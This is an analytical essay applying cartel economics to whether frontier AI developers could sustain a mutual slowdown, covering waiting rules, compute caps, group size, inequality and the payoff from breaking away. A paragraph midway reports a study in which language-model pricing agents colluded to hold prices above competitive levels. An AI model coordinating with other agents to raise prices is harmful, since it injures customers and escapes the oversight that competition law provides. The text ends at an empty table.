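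The waiting rules do better in the same model. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These longer figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. A fair comparison should also account for the training delay happening only once, while the waits recur with every new model.

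Critics found even the waits far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

Anthropic chose all of this without any promise from its rivals, so neither measure is part of an agreement yet. But both are specific enough for other developers to copy.

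### What talking adds in the laboratory

In the theory of repeated games, talking doesn't change whether cheating is profitable, because nobody can enforce what the firms say. It may still help them choose among the many possible outcomes. Economists can rarely observe this in real markets because they see only the cartels that authorities have caught. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, therefore set up small markets at the University of Exeter in which they could allow or prevent communication.

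The 168 participants were students, and each played one firm in a group of two, four, six or eight. In every round, each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100 for an identical product that cost nothing to make. The computer simulated 300 customers who bought from the cheapest firm, and firms that tied for the lowest price split the sales. The firms in a group then saw one another's prices and profits. The groups stayed together for 29 rounds without talking and another 24 in which they could exchange typed messages for one minute before setting prices. Nobody knew when either part would end, because after the 20th round each part had a five-in-six chance of continuing to another round.

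That chance works like a discount factor of about 0.83. Ivaldi and colleagues' threshold of one half for two firms competing on price also applies here, and with n firms it becomes (n − 1)/n.

| Firms in the group | Critical discount factor | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
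| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the firms could talk. Groups of four gained the most from talking, because pairs had already kept prices fairly high without it and larger groups found it harder to keep prices high even with messages. The evidence that groups of four gain the most is weaker than the evidence that talking raises prices. The difference between groups of four and pairs just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and Fonseca and Normann warned against treating four as a special number.

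Friedman's condition also leaves out the effect of talking, which was large in these figures. Groups of four met the condition comfortably, yet their price was close to zero without talking. Groups of eight kept their price above 50 when they could talk, even though they failed the condition.

Talking still helped after the conversations ended. Fonseca and Normann had six more groups of four talk first and then play without talking. Their average price without talking was 67, though it drifted downward, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. The average stayed below 6 in groups that never talked, so practice alone does not explain the difference. A few early conversations might therefore support restraint for some time. Talking was much less useful for repairing an agreement. When the price had fallen below 99, it returned to the maximum in the next round only 9% of the time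 in groups of four and 1% of the time in groups of eight.

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports similar tests in which firms chose quantities, which is closer to a cap on compute. Two firms again found it easier than larger groups did to collude without talking, so they have less reason to risk an illegal cartel.

### Essays in place of meetings

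The chief executives have so far discussed a slowdown mostly through public posts. The students had a better way to talk, because they could question one another before every decision. Their task was also easier, because they were choosing one number and all knew that a high price would be profitable.

Public statements seem to be less effective than conversation. Fonseca and Normann note that in earlier repeated experiments, one-sided price announcements typically lost their effect over time, while conversation among all the firms could keep prices high. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compares non-binding announcements with free written discussion and finds that announcements helped firms settle on a high price only in some kinds of market.

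What the firms say also matters. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, found that communication raised prices only if it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. By this standard, saying "Dario is right" could do very little, and the 14-day wait is a clear improvement. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) separated hard information, which firms can verify, from soft information, which they cannot. Soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly. Audited compute figures therefore probably won't produce an agreement among AI developers by themselves. The companies also need to tell one another what they intend to do.

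A simple rule can probably spread through essays. OpenAI or Google could adopt a 14-day wait tomorrow without a meeting, and each would know roughly what the other had promised. A compute cap or a coordinated pause would be much harder to arrange this way, because the companies would have to work through hundreds of borderline cases and trade concessions over them. The companies themselves, a shared auditor or a government agency would have to conduct those talks. Even the 14-day rule would need some discussion, because Anthropic's wait begins only when a model "advances the frontier of capabilities", and a rival that copied the rule could decide that its own new model did not.

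## How many firms there are and how unequal they are

Even after every developer has accepted the same terms, an agreement is harder to maintain in a large group than in a small one, because each member of the large group has more to gain by cheating and less to lose.

### Why each extra member makes cheating more attractive

When firms compete on price with an identical product, a cheater can take almost the whole joint profit for one period, but the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose n firms with identical costs share a monopoly profit of 100 per period equally. In Friedman's condition, C is then 100/n, D is 100 and N is 0, so the critical discount factor is

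(100 − 100/n)/(100 − 0) = 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Ivaldi and colleagues also express this limit as an interest rate. With n firms, the agreement holds if the rate per period is at most 1/(n − 1), which is 100% for two firms, 33% for four and 11% for ten.

The number of firms matters less if they limit quantities, as the two mining companies did. A company that secretly mines more ore cannot take the whole market, because every extra ton lowers the price of all the ore it sells. When the price falls in a straight line as output rises, the critical discount factor for n firms is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1). Fonseca and colleagues calculated this factor for the groups of two, four and six firms in their experiment.

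| Number of equal firms | Critical discount factor, firms set prices | Critical discount factor, firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The quantity column is probably the better guide for a cap on training compute, because many customers would take months to switch to a secretly trained stronger model and some would never switch. In that column, going from two developers to four raises the threshold by only 0.08, compared with 0.25 if the best model immediately won every customer.

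### The smallest member

Firms rarely share a market equally. If a firm's share of the joint profit is s, then C is 100 × s, while D and N stay at 100 and 0. The firm's critical discount factor is therefore 1 − s. The table gives this factor for four firms with shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10%, along with the value of complying and of breaching when the actual discount factor is 0.8.

| Share of joint profit | Critical discount factor | Value of complying | Value of breaching |
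|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 250 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 125 | 100 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 75 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 50 | 100 |

The two smaller firms would cheat, although four equal firms with the same discount factor would all comply. Because one cheater is enough to start the price war, this group needs a discount factor of 0.9, the same as a cartel of ten equal firms would need.

The larger members can save the agreement by giving up part of their share. With a discount factor of 0.8, every firm needs at least 20% of the profit, so a division of 40, 20, 20 and 20 would work. The leader would give up ten percentage points but still earn far more than in a price war. Below a discount factor of 0.75, no division works, because each of the four firms would need more than a quarter of the profit.

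Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, because firms with the same product and costs would have little reason to have different shares. Unequal shares usually reflect an underlying difference, such as cheaper production or a larger plant. Depending on the difference, the firm most tempted to cheat may be the largest.

### Differences in cost and capacity

Suppose customers will pay up to $100 for a ton of ore. One company digs it for $20 a ton and the other for $40. They agree to charge $100 and split sales equally. For every ton sold in the market, the low-cost company earns $40 on average. It could earn almost $80 by charging slightly less and taking all the customers. In the price war that follows, it can charge just under $40 and still earn almost $20 a ton, while its rival sells nothing. Its critical discount factor is (80 − 40)/(80 − 20), or 0.67, compared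 with 0.5 for the high-cost company.

In this model, from Ivaldi and colleagues, the efficient firm is more tempted to break the agreement because its rival cannot hurt it much. Giving the efficient firm a larger share of sales makes the agreement easier to keep, up to a point. If it gets 57% of sales, both firms have a critical discount factor of 0.57. Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a firm with a better product. An AI developer that gets more capability out of each hour of chip time may be in a similar position, since it would expect to do well in an open race.

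Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, studied firms with different capacities. Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to $1 for one unit, which costs nothing to make, and four firms can supply 60, 30, 18 and 12 units. If they collude, they charge $1 and divide the customers in proportion to capacity, so the largest firm sells 50 units. It can sell 60 by undercutting the others. Even in a price war, it can still sell 40 units at $1, because its rivals can serve only 60 of the customers. Its critical discount factor is therefore (60 − 50)/(60 − 40), or 0.5.

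If each of the four firms could supply 30 units, each would sell 25 under the agreement, and a cheater would gain only five customers. In a price war, it could count on ten. The critical discount factor would be (30 − 25)/(30 − 10), or 0.25. For agreements in which each firm's market share stays constant, Compte and colleagues proved that the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity when the smaller firms together cannot serve the whole market. The main difficulty in that case is keeping the largest firm from cheating. If the smaller firms can serve everyone, they can push the largest firm's profit down to zero, and the critical discount factor depends on total capacity instead. Once every firm can serve the whole market alone, it is 1 − 1/n again.

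Compte and colleagues applied the model to French bottled water, where Nestlé made a bid for Perrier in 1992. Perrier could bottle more water than the entire market bought, while Nestlé and the third large producer, BSN, could each supply about a third of it. These capacities imply a critical discount factor of about 0.6. Nestlé planned to buy Perrier and pass Perrier's Volvic spring to BSN. That would have left two similar companies, each able to supply the whole country, and lowered the critical discount factor to 0.5. The European Commission was worried about such an equal pair, and allowed the purchase only after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and three billion liters of capacity to another company.

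In *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, Vasconcelos (2005) modeled firms that choose how much to produce and own unequal shares of an asset that lowers their costs, such as the best seams of ore. The smallest firm is the most tempted to break the agreement, because its quota is small, while the largest is the most tempted not to punish a cheater. Punishment means flooding the market at a low price, and the firm with the most sales loses the most money from that. Collusion therefore becomes harder when the largest firm grows or the smallest shrinks.

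These models differ on which firm will cheat, but in all of them inequality tends to make agreements harder to keep. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, also found that when each firm sees only its own sales and prices, similar capacities help firms collude. But Compte and colleagues found that one very large firm can make collusion easier when the industry has far more capacity than it needs.

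### Markets in the laboratory

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) tested the effect of the number of firms, using groups of two, three, four and five players. Each player ran one firm and chose its output in every round. Players faced the same rivals throughout and could not talk to each other. The price started at 100 and fell by one for every unit the group produced, and each unit cost 1 to make. The group's total profit was highest at 49.5 units. If each firm considered only its own profit in the current round, total output would in theory be 66 units with two firms, about 74 with three, 79 with four and 82.5 with five.

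In experiments by Huck and colleagues, some pairs produced less than theory predicts for competing firms. Groups of three tended to produce the predicted amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually produced at least the predicted amount. Their review of earlier experiments also found that, on average, only pairs produced less than predicted.

Later experiments support the main finding but suggest that collusion drops less suddenly after two firms. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments involving 368 participants, and found that tacit collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. Practice does not seem to help larger groups sustain collusion. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let players continue for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude,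 but no group of four did so permanently.

Inequality among firms has a separate effect. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) describes an earlier experiment by Fonseca and Normann in which students set prices for firms with limited capacity. The firms in each market could supply 402 units in total, divided among them in one of four ways.

| Capacities of the firms | Largest firm's share of capacity | Rank by average price |
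|---|---|---|
| 201 and 201 | 50% | 1 (highest) |
| 268 and 134 | 67% | 2 |
| 134, 134 and 134 | 33% | 3 |
| 160, 134 and 108 | 40% | 4 (lowest) |

Prices were lower when the firms were unequal, both with two firms and with three. But the number of firms mattered more, since two unequal firms charged more than three equal ones. The model of Compte and colleagues suggests that prices should instead be highest where the largest firm has the smallest share of capacity. It therefore predicts the effect of inequality better than the effect of adding a firm.

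Players could not communicate in any of these experiments. Fonseca and colleagues ran quantity-setting markets of two, four and six firms with 180 participants, and players in half of the markets could exchange typed messages. In the markets with messages, the number of firms had no significant effect on the outcome. In the Exeter markets, where firms set prices, larger groups still did worse than pairs when they could talk.

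AI agents show a similar but less regular pattern. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told language models to set prices that would maximize long-term profit. Two agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. Pairing a patient agent with one that considered only immediate profit reduced the markup to 10%, and giving one agent less data about its rival's past prices reduced it to 7%. Pairing models of different sizes had almost no effect, with a markup of 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

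### What real cartels look like

The cartels that authorities have caught have more members, and less equal ones, than the two or three firms of similar size that theory and laboratory experiments might lead one to expect in most cartels. Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the European Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members, and 85% had fewer than ten. In four older collections of cases, the median was between six and ten.

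The members were often very unequal in size too. In one type of cartel, the largest member made about half of the group's sales and the next largest a fifth or less. In another, neither of the two largest made much more than a third of the group's sales. The median cartel covered about 90% of its market, but seven of the 41 covered less than 70%.

These results contrast with the Commission's view of tacit collusion. When the Commission reviews a merger, it has to judge whether the remaining firms could collude without talking. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, found that it rarely expected them to, except in markets with two firms of roughly equal size. Only five of the 41 cartels had that structure.

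The number of firms in an industry is also a poor guide to where cartels form. Fonseca and colleagues quote several surveys, including Levenstein and Suslow (2006), which found "no simple relationship" between concentration and the likelihood of collusion. One explanation is that pairs of firms that collude tacitly never appear in the statistics. Another is that high cartel prices keep weak firms in business, which raises the number of members. Successful cartels may also differ from those that authorities catch.

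The cartel cases are encouraging for AI developers in one respect. Groups of four or five companies have often managed to hold back by talking to one another, although a group of that size whose members are unequal would be unlikely to do so just by watching one another.

### How many frontier developers there are

The count of firms is smallest when measured by revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its recent pace of sales extended to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

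If these two companies were the whole market, Anthropic would have 62% of it and OpenAI 38%. By the simple share formula, Anthropic's critical discount factor would be 0.38 and OpenAI's would be 0.62. The shares themselves are uncertain. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) noted in October that earlier reports had overstated OpenAI's revenue by about $20 billion. At the earlier figure of $70 billion, OpenAI's share would be 46%.

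Revenue is also a poor measure of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which earn most of their money from other businesses and can spend it on AI. Google DeepMind belongs at the frontier because of its models, however much they earn. Counting the companies whose leaders took part in the 2026 debate gives a longer list.

| Definition of the frontier | Developers | Number | Critical discount factor if equal (prices) | Critical discount factor if equal (quantities) |
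|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest revenue among companies that mainly sell AI | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus Google for the capability of its models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Leaders who publicly welcomed pacing in September | The same three and SpaceX | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus Meta, whose chief scientist signed the July letter | The same four and Meta | 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

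Adding three Chinese developers would raise the number of companies to eight and the price-setting threshold to 0.875. Including more companies therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, but any company left out isn't bound by it.

Defining the frontier by capability requires a cutoff. Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Counting every developer within six months of the leader would probably include several companies, while a two-week cutoff might include only one, and a single new model could change which one. Public test scores can also mislead, because a company may have a stronger model it uses only internally.

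Ranking the companies by compute could produce a different order again. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, but that figure reflects its plans rather than the chips it has now. Google designs its own AI chips and may rank higher by compute than by revenue from models. Compute is arguably the most useful of these measures for a restraint agreement, because it limits both what a company could gain by breaking the agreement and how strongly its rivals could respond.

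The capacity model may fit AI better than the simple share formula. A developer with a much better AI model would need enough chips to serve its new customers, and rivals short of chips could not quickly win those customers back. The company with the most compute could therefore be harder to hold to an agreement than the one with the smallest market share.

### The leader, the laggard and a frozen ranking

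In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the communication scholar Dave Karpf argues that Anthropic is currently winning the race and that all of the proposals in Amodei's September plan would benefit it. For example, the government would require other companies to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions.

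Even a leader that cares only about profit has good reason to want a slowdown, because it already has the largest market share and could lose that position in an open race. A laggard has less to lose and could gain much more by secretly moving ahead. Suppose a breach is worth 15 to either company and an open race is worth 6, as in the earlier example, but a slowdown is now worth 13 to the leader and only 7 to the laggard. The leader's critical discount factor is then (15 − 13)/(15 − 6), or 0.22, and the laggard's is (15 − 7)/(15 − 6), or 0.89.

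The laggard has even less reason to comply if it expects to catch up, because a slowdown may freeze the ranking. If it expects an open race to be worth 8 to it, complying would be worth less than racing, and no discount factor would be high enough to make it comply.

Anthropic's rise shows what a trailing firm could give up by agreeing to freeze market shares. At the end of 2025, it had annualized revenue of $9 billion, around 30% of the roughly $30 billion it and OpenAI had together, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By August, it had $65 billion of the pair's $105 billion, or about 62%. An agreement that froze their shares in January would have kept Anthropic at less than half the share it reached by August.

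OpenAI is now behind in revenue, and its results for the latest quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections. If it expects to keep losing ground, a slowdown would protect its remaining position. If it thinks its next model will put it back in the lead, as new models have done for companies in this industry before, it would lose by waiting. Outsiders cannot tell which OpenAI expects, and it might have reason to hide this during negotiations.

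The leading firm also has reasons to break an agreement. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year, which is more than its current annual revenue. If a slowdown reduced its growth, complying would become less valuable to Anthropic, and it would still owe the same amount.

The form of the limit determines how much of the larger developer's lead remains. Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 50, and each would normally use 64% for capabilities research. If both may use only 20%, they have 20 and 10 units for research, so the larger developer still does twice as much. A cap of 10 units each makes them equal, but the larger developer has to cut its research from 64 units to 10, while the smaller one cuts from 32 to 10.

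The percentage rule resembles the proportional division that Compte and colleagues found easiest for a cartel to keep. However, the firms in their model have fixed capacities and care only about profit. An AI developer may also hope to overtake its rivals, which a proportional rule makes harder while the agreement lasts. Under the equal ceiling, the leader would lose the advantage it had paid for. The developers could compromise, for example by letting the smaller company use 30% of its compute and the larger one 20%. The smaller company would then do 15 units of research to the leader's 20. This would narrow the gap, but the smaller company would also be able to develop new capabilities faster than under the 20% rule.

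## Repeated dealings and the size of the prize for breaking away

A company that breaks an agreement earns extra profit until the others respond, so cheating is less attractive if they can respond quickly. The examples so far measured this delay in periods of unspecified length. Among AI developers, a period could be two weeks or two years, depending on what they agree to limit.

### The time between moves

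Suppose the yearly interest rate is r and firms can change what they do only every T years. The discount factor from one move to the next is then

δ = exp(−rT).

At an interest rate of 10%, the discount factor δ is 0.95 for firms that move every six months and 0.82 for firms that move every two years. Six equal firms that compete on price can keep an agreement only if δ is at least about 0.83, so they could keep one if they moved every six months but not if they moved every two years.

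Solving for T gives the longest gap between moves at which the agreement still holds. The last column of the table is for companies that also think the present contest has a one-in-three chance of ending each year. That chance has about the same effect as a 50% interest rate.

| Number of equal firms | Longest gap at 10% a year | Longest gap at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 years | 17 months |
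| 3 | 4.1 years | 10 months |
| 4 | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| 6 | 1.8 years | 4 months |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 2.5 months |

Ivaldi and colleagues found that the threshold is the same whether firms sell only once every few periods or sell all the time but can change their prices only that often. How often firms can react therefore matters more than how often they sell.

A large buyer can weaken a cartel by combining its purchases into fewer, larger orders. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk, which made each order more valuable and the next one more distant. Suppose two firms normally share a profit of 100 per period and have a discount factor of 0.9. A firm that undercuts its partner on an ordinary order gains 50 and gives up later profits worth 450 today. If one order is worth more than nine ordinary ones, the gain from undercutting exceeds 450 and the firm will cheat.

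### How often AI developers move

New models come out every few months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By November 17, the blogger Willison (2026) was comparing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If developers agreed on release dates, they could have several chances a year to respond to a breach.

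Large training runs have been less regular. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months after its model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026. Before Spud, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. These gaps are close to the half-yearly and two-yearly cases above, so an agreement among six such companies might have failed at the earlier two-year pace and held at the later six-month pace.

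Developers can redirect their chips much faster than they can finish a training run. On August 7, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A developer could therefore begin to retaliate within days. But gw reports that the largest runs take three to four months, so a cheater might not face a stronger rival for that long.

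Developers could also make their dealings more frequent by dividing progress into small steps. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), his plan would have each developer adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the limits are close together, a company that secretly crosses one gains only a small step. A single limit on the whole next generation would, like a bulk vaccine order, offer a larger prize for breaking away.

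A limit on loss still leaves developers other ways to get ahead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A developer could make similar gains between two limits without breaking the agreement.

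### Temporary booms and lasting growth

A temporary boom tempts firms to undercut each other, as a large order does. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) describes a market in which firms see how high demand is before they set their prices, and demand today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow. The gain from undercutting rises with today's demand, but the loss from punishment stays the same because it depends on average future demand.

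In the running example, each firm earns 10 per period by complying, 15 in the period of a breach and 6 in each period afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.6, complying is worth 25 and breaching 24, so the agreement just holds. If a boom raises all profits by half for one period, complying is worth 15 in that period plus 15 from later periods, or 30 in total, while breaching is worth 22.5 plus 9, or 31.5, so both firms would cheat.

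Rotemberg and Saloner expected the cartel to survive, because its members can lower their price during the boom until cheating is no longer profitable, and then raise it again. AI developers could do something similar by loosening their limit whenever a breakthrough seemed close, but that is probably when a safety agreement would need to be strictest.

The working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), applies the idea to an American railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. The cartel's worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years in which the railroads carried the most grain. Low prices might have attracted that traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also checked how long ice had closed the competing route across the Great Lakes, and found the longest closures in 1881 and 1885. The lakes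 were closed for almost as long in 1883 without a price war, which they attributed to a poor harvest.

They also cited a study by the economist Bresnahan of American carmakers, who seem to have competed on price in 1955, when production rose by 45%, and colluded in the slower years before and after. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which covers manufacturing industries, is less favorable to the model and reports little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It does find that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the model predicts.

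Lasting growth can make an agreement easier to keep, because the profits at risk later are larger than those available now. If profits grow by a fraction g each period, firms with a discount factor of δ act as if it were (1 + g)δ. Ivaldi and colleagues calculated that two firms competing on price need a discount factor of at least 1/(2(1 + g)) to sustain an agreement. This threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.42 if the market grows by 20% per period, and rises to 0.63 if it shrinks by 20%. The calculation assumes that growth does not attract new competitors.

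In *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (1997), Bagwell and Staiger found that when fast growth tends to continue, cartels can keep prices at least as high in booms as in recessions. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington also allowed expectations to change, and found that the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, collusion is hardest at the start of a recession, when demand is still high but falling.

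The leading AI companies may expect different rates of growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose ninefold in the ten months to October, while OpenAI's did not change between September and November. If each expects its recent trend to continue, Anthropic has more future profit to protect.

AI progress has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures to compare the rate of improvement before and after February 2026. On their measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, six months of secret training would bring as much progress as three and a half years at the old one.

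This could be a temporary boom. gw thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used spare computing power. If so, a secret run would be unusually rewarding now, and an agreement would become easier to keep once the backlog was used up. Amodei, however, thinks AI has been advancing much faster since the summer mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In that case the faster pace will probably last. Future profits may then be larger, but a company will also be able to gain a larger lead before its rivals respond.

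### The prospect of a drastic innovation

A drastic innovation is one that drives the innovator's rivals out of the market. The mere possibility of one weakens an agreement, because firms care less about a future in which they may no longer be competing. Ivaldi and colleagues modeled two firms competing on price, with a probability ρ (rho) in each period that one of them makes such an innovation. Their critical discount factor is

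1/(2(1 − ρ)).

It is 0.56 if ρ is 10% and 0.67 if ρ is 25%. If ρ is above 50%, no firm is patient enough to keep the agreement. The result is the same if an outsider makes the innovation and replaces both firms.

Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research very unlikely in any industry, because research results are uncertain, projects take a long time and rivals are hard to monitor.

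In their model, a firm is equally likely to innovate whether or not it keeps the agreement. But an AI restraint agreement would limit the research that might produce the innovation, so a company that broke it would also improve its chance of innovating.

### A prize for breaking away

Suppose a breach gives a company a probability q of gaining a decisive lead, worth 500 in today's money. It still earns 15 in the first period. If it fails to gain the lead, its rivals return to full competition and its later profits are worth 54, as before. At a discount factor of 0.9, the breach is worth

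15 + 500q + 54(1 − q) = 69 + 446q.

With a 10% chance of success, breaching is worth 113.6, compared with 100 for complying. The agreement fails once the chance of success, q, exceeds 31/446, or about 7%. The prize of 500 is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a small chance of a very large gain can outweigh a punishment that would otherwise deter a breach. If the prize were 1,000, a chance of just over 3% would make breaching worthwhile.

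Punishment affects only a cheater that fails to win. Once a company has a decisive lead, its rivals can't take away its customers or its advantage by returning to full speed. Harsher punishment therefore helps only up to a point. Even if the others could reduce a failed cheater's later profits to zero, the agreement would still fail at any q above 17%.

More patient companies would not solve the problem, because the prize also comes as future income. At a discount factor of 0.9, a prize of 500 is worth the same as an income of about 56 in every later period. A company that cared almost as much about the distant future as about today would still cheat for that income if its chance of winning were above about 8%.

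A similar problem arises when firms agree not to build new factories. Once a firm has secretly built a large plant, its rivals may have to accept a smaller share of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues cite research by the economist Kühn showing that such an agreement cannot work if plants last forever and demand never grows. If plants wear out, rivals get another chance to respond when the cheater replaces its own. AI models become outdated much faster than factories, so a lead can be permanent only if each model gives its developer a lasting advantage in building the next.

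The example also assumes that nobody wins an open race. If one of two equal companies were certain to win the 500, each could expect about 250 from racing, so on profit alone neither would accept an agreement worth 100.

### A known last round

In theory, an agreement fails from the start if the companies know which round will be the last, because they expect cheating in that round and so have no reason to hold back in earlier ones.

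Rotemberg and Saloner suspected that the grain railroads reasoned similarly. Around midwinter, the railroads could have estimated from the thickness of the ice roughly when the Great Lakes would open. A late opening meant high demand for rail transport and probably a price war. A railroad that expected a price war anyway had less to lose by cutting its prices immediately. The price wars of 1881 and 1884 both began around January.

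OpenAI has published a date that could have the same effect. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. A rival convinced that this system would decide the contest would have only about 15 months left to compete, enough for two or three more large training runs at intervals of five to six months.

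But March 2028 is a target that OpenAI may miss, and another company may get there first. The automated researcher is also meant to work under human supervision, and its arrival would not necessarily end competition. An uncertain end weakens an agreement much less than a known one, because there is always some chance of another round in which a cheater can be punished. The uncertainty has the same effect as a higher interest rate, as in the last column of the table above.

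The developers should therefore avoid creating a last round themselves. A pause that expires after two years would give every member a reason to prepare a secret training run for the final months. Pachocki's plan has an advantage because it ties the limit to a safety milestone instead of a date, although members may still be able to see the milestone approaching.

### Could one developer win outright?

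The best argument for a winner-take-all outcome is that AI can speed up its own development. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path three months behind. If capability doubles every three months, the leader's model is twice as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. A leader that far ahead might secure customers and computing power before the rival could respond.

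OpenAI's figures show that AI already does a large amount of research work. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, but agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate will limit it.

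A lead could also become permanent if customers benefit from using the same product as others. Ivaldi and colleagues note that in such markets, a firm that gains a few customers may attract many more and keep them. There is little sign of this in AI so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, which would have been difficult if OpenAI's early lead had locked customers in.

The technical lead has changed hands too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) traces how OpenAI pulled ahead after its rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and how Anthropic caught up and took the lead after a similar acceleration in late 2025. In November, Willison wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring slightly lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. OpenAI was this close even though, according to gw, it had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years.

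Some advances are also cheap to match. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the small company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of about $500,000. This suggests a lead based on computing power alone may not last. But a more efficient method can also create a lead if its inventor keeps it secret. Magic also compared its work with open-weight models, not with the strongest private ones.

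At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI, and Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter. Google can support its AI work with profits from its other businesses. None of the three has driven the others out of the market.

In the running example, the length of a lead makes a large difference. Suppose a company that successfully breaches the agreement earns about 56 per period until the others catch up, and 6 per period after that.

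| How long the lead lasts | Chance of success above which the agreement fails |
|---|---|
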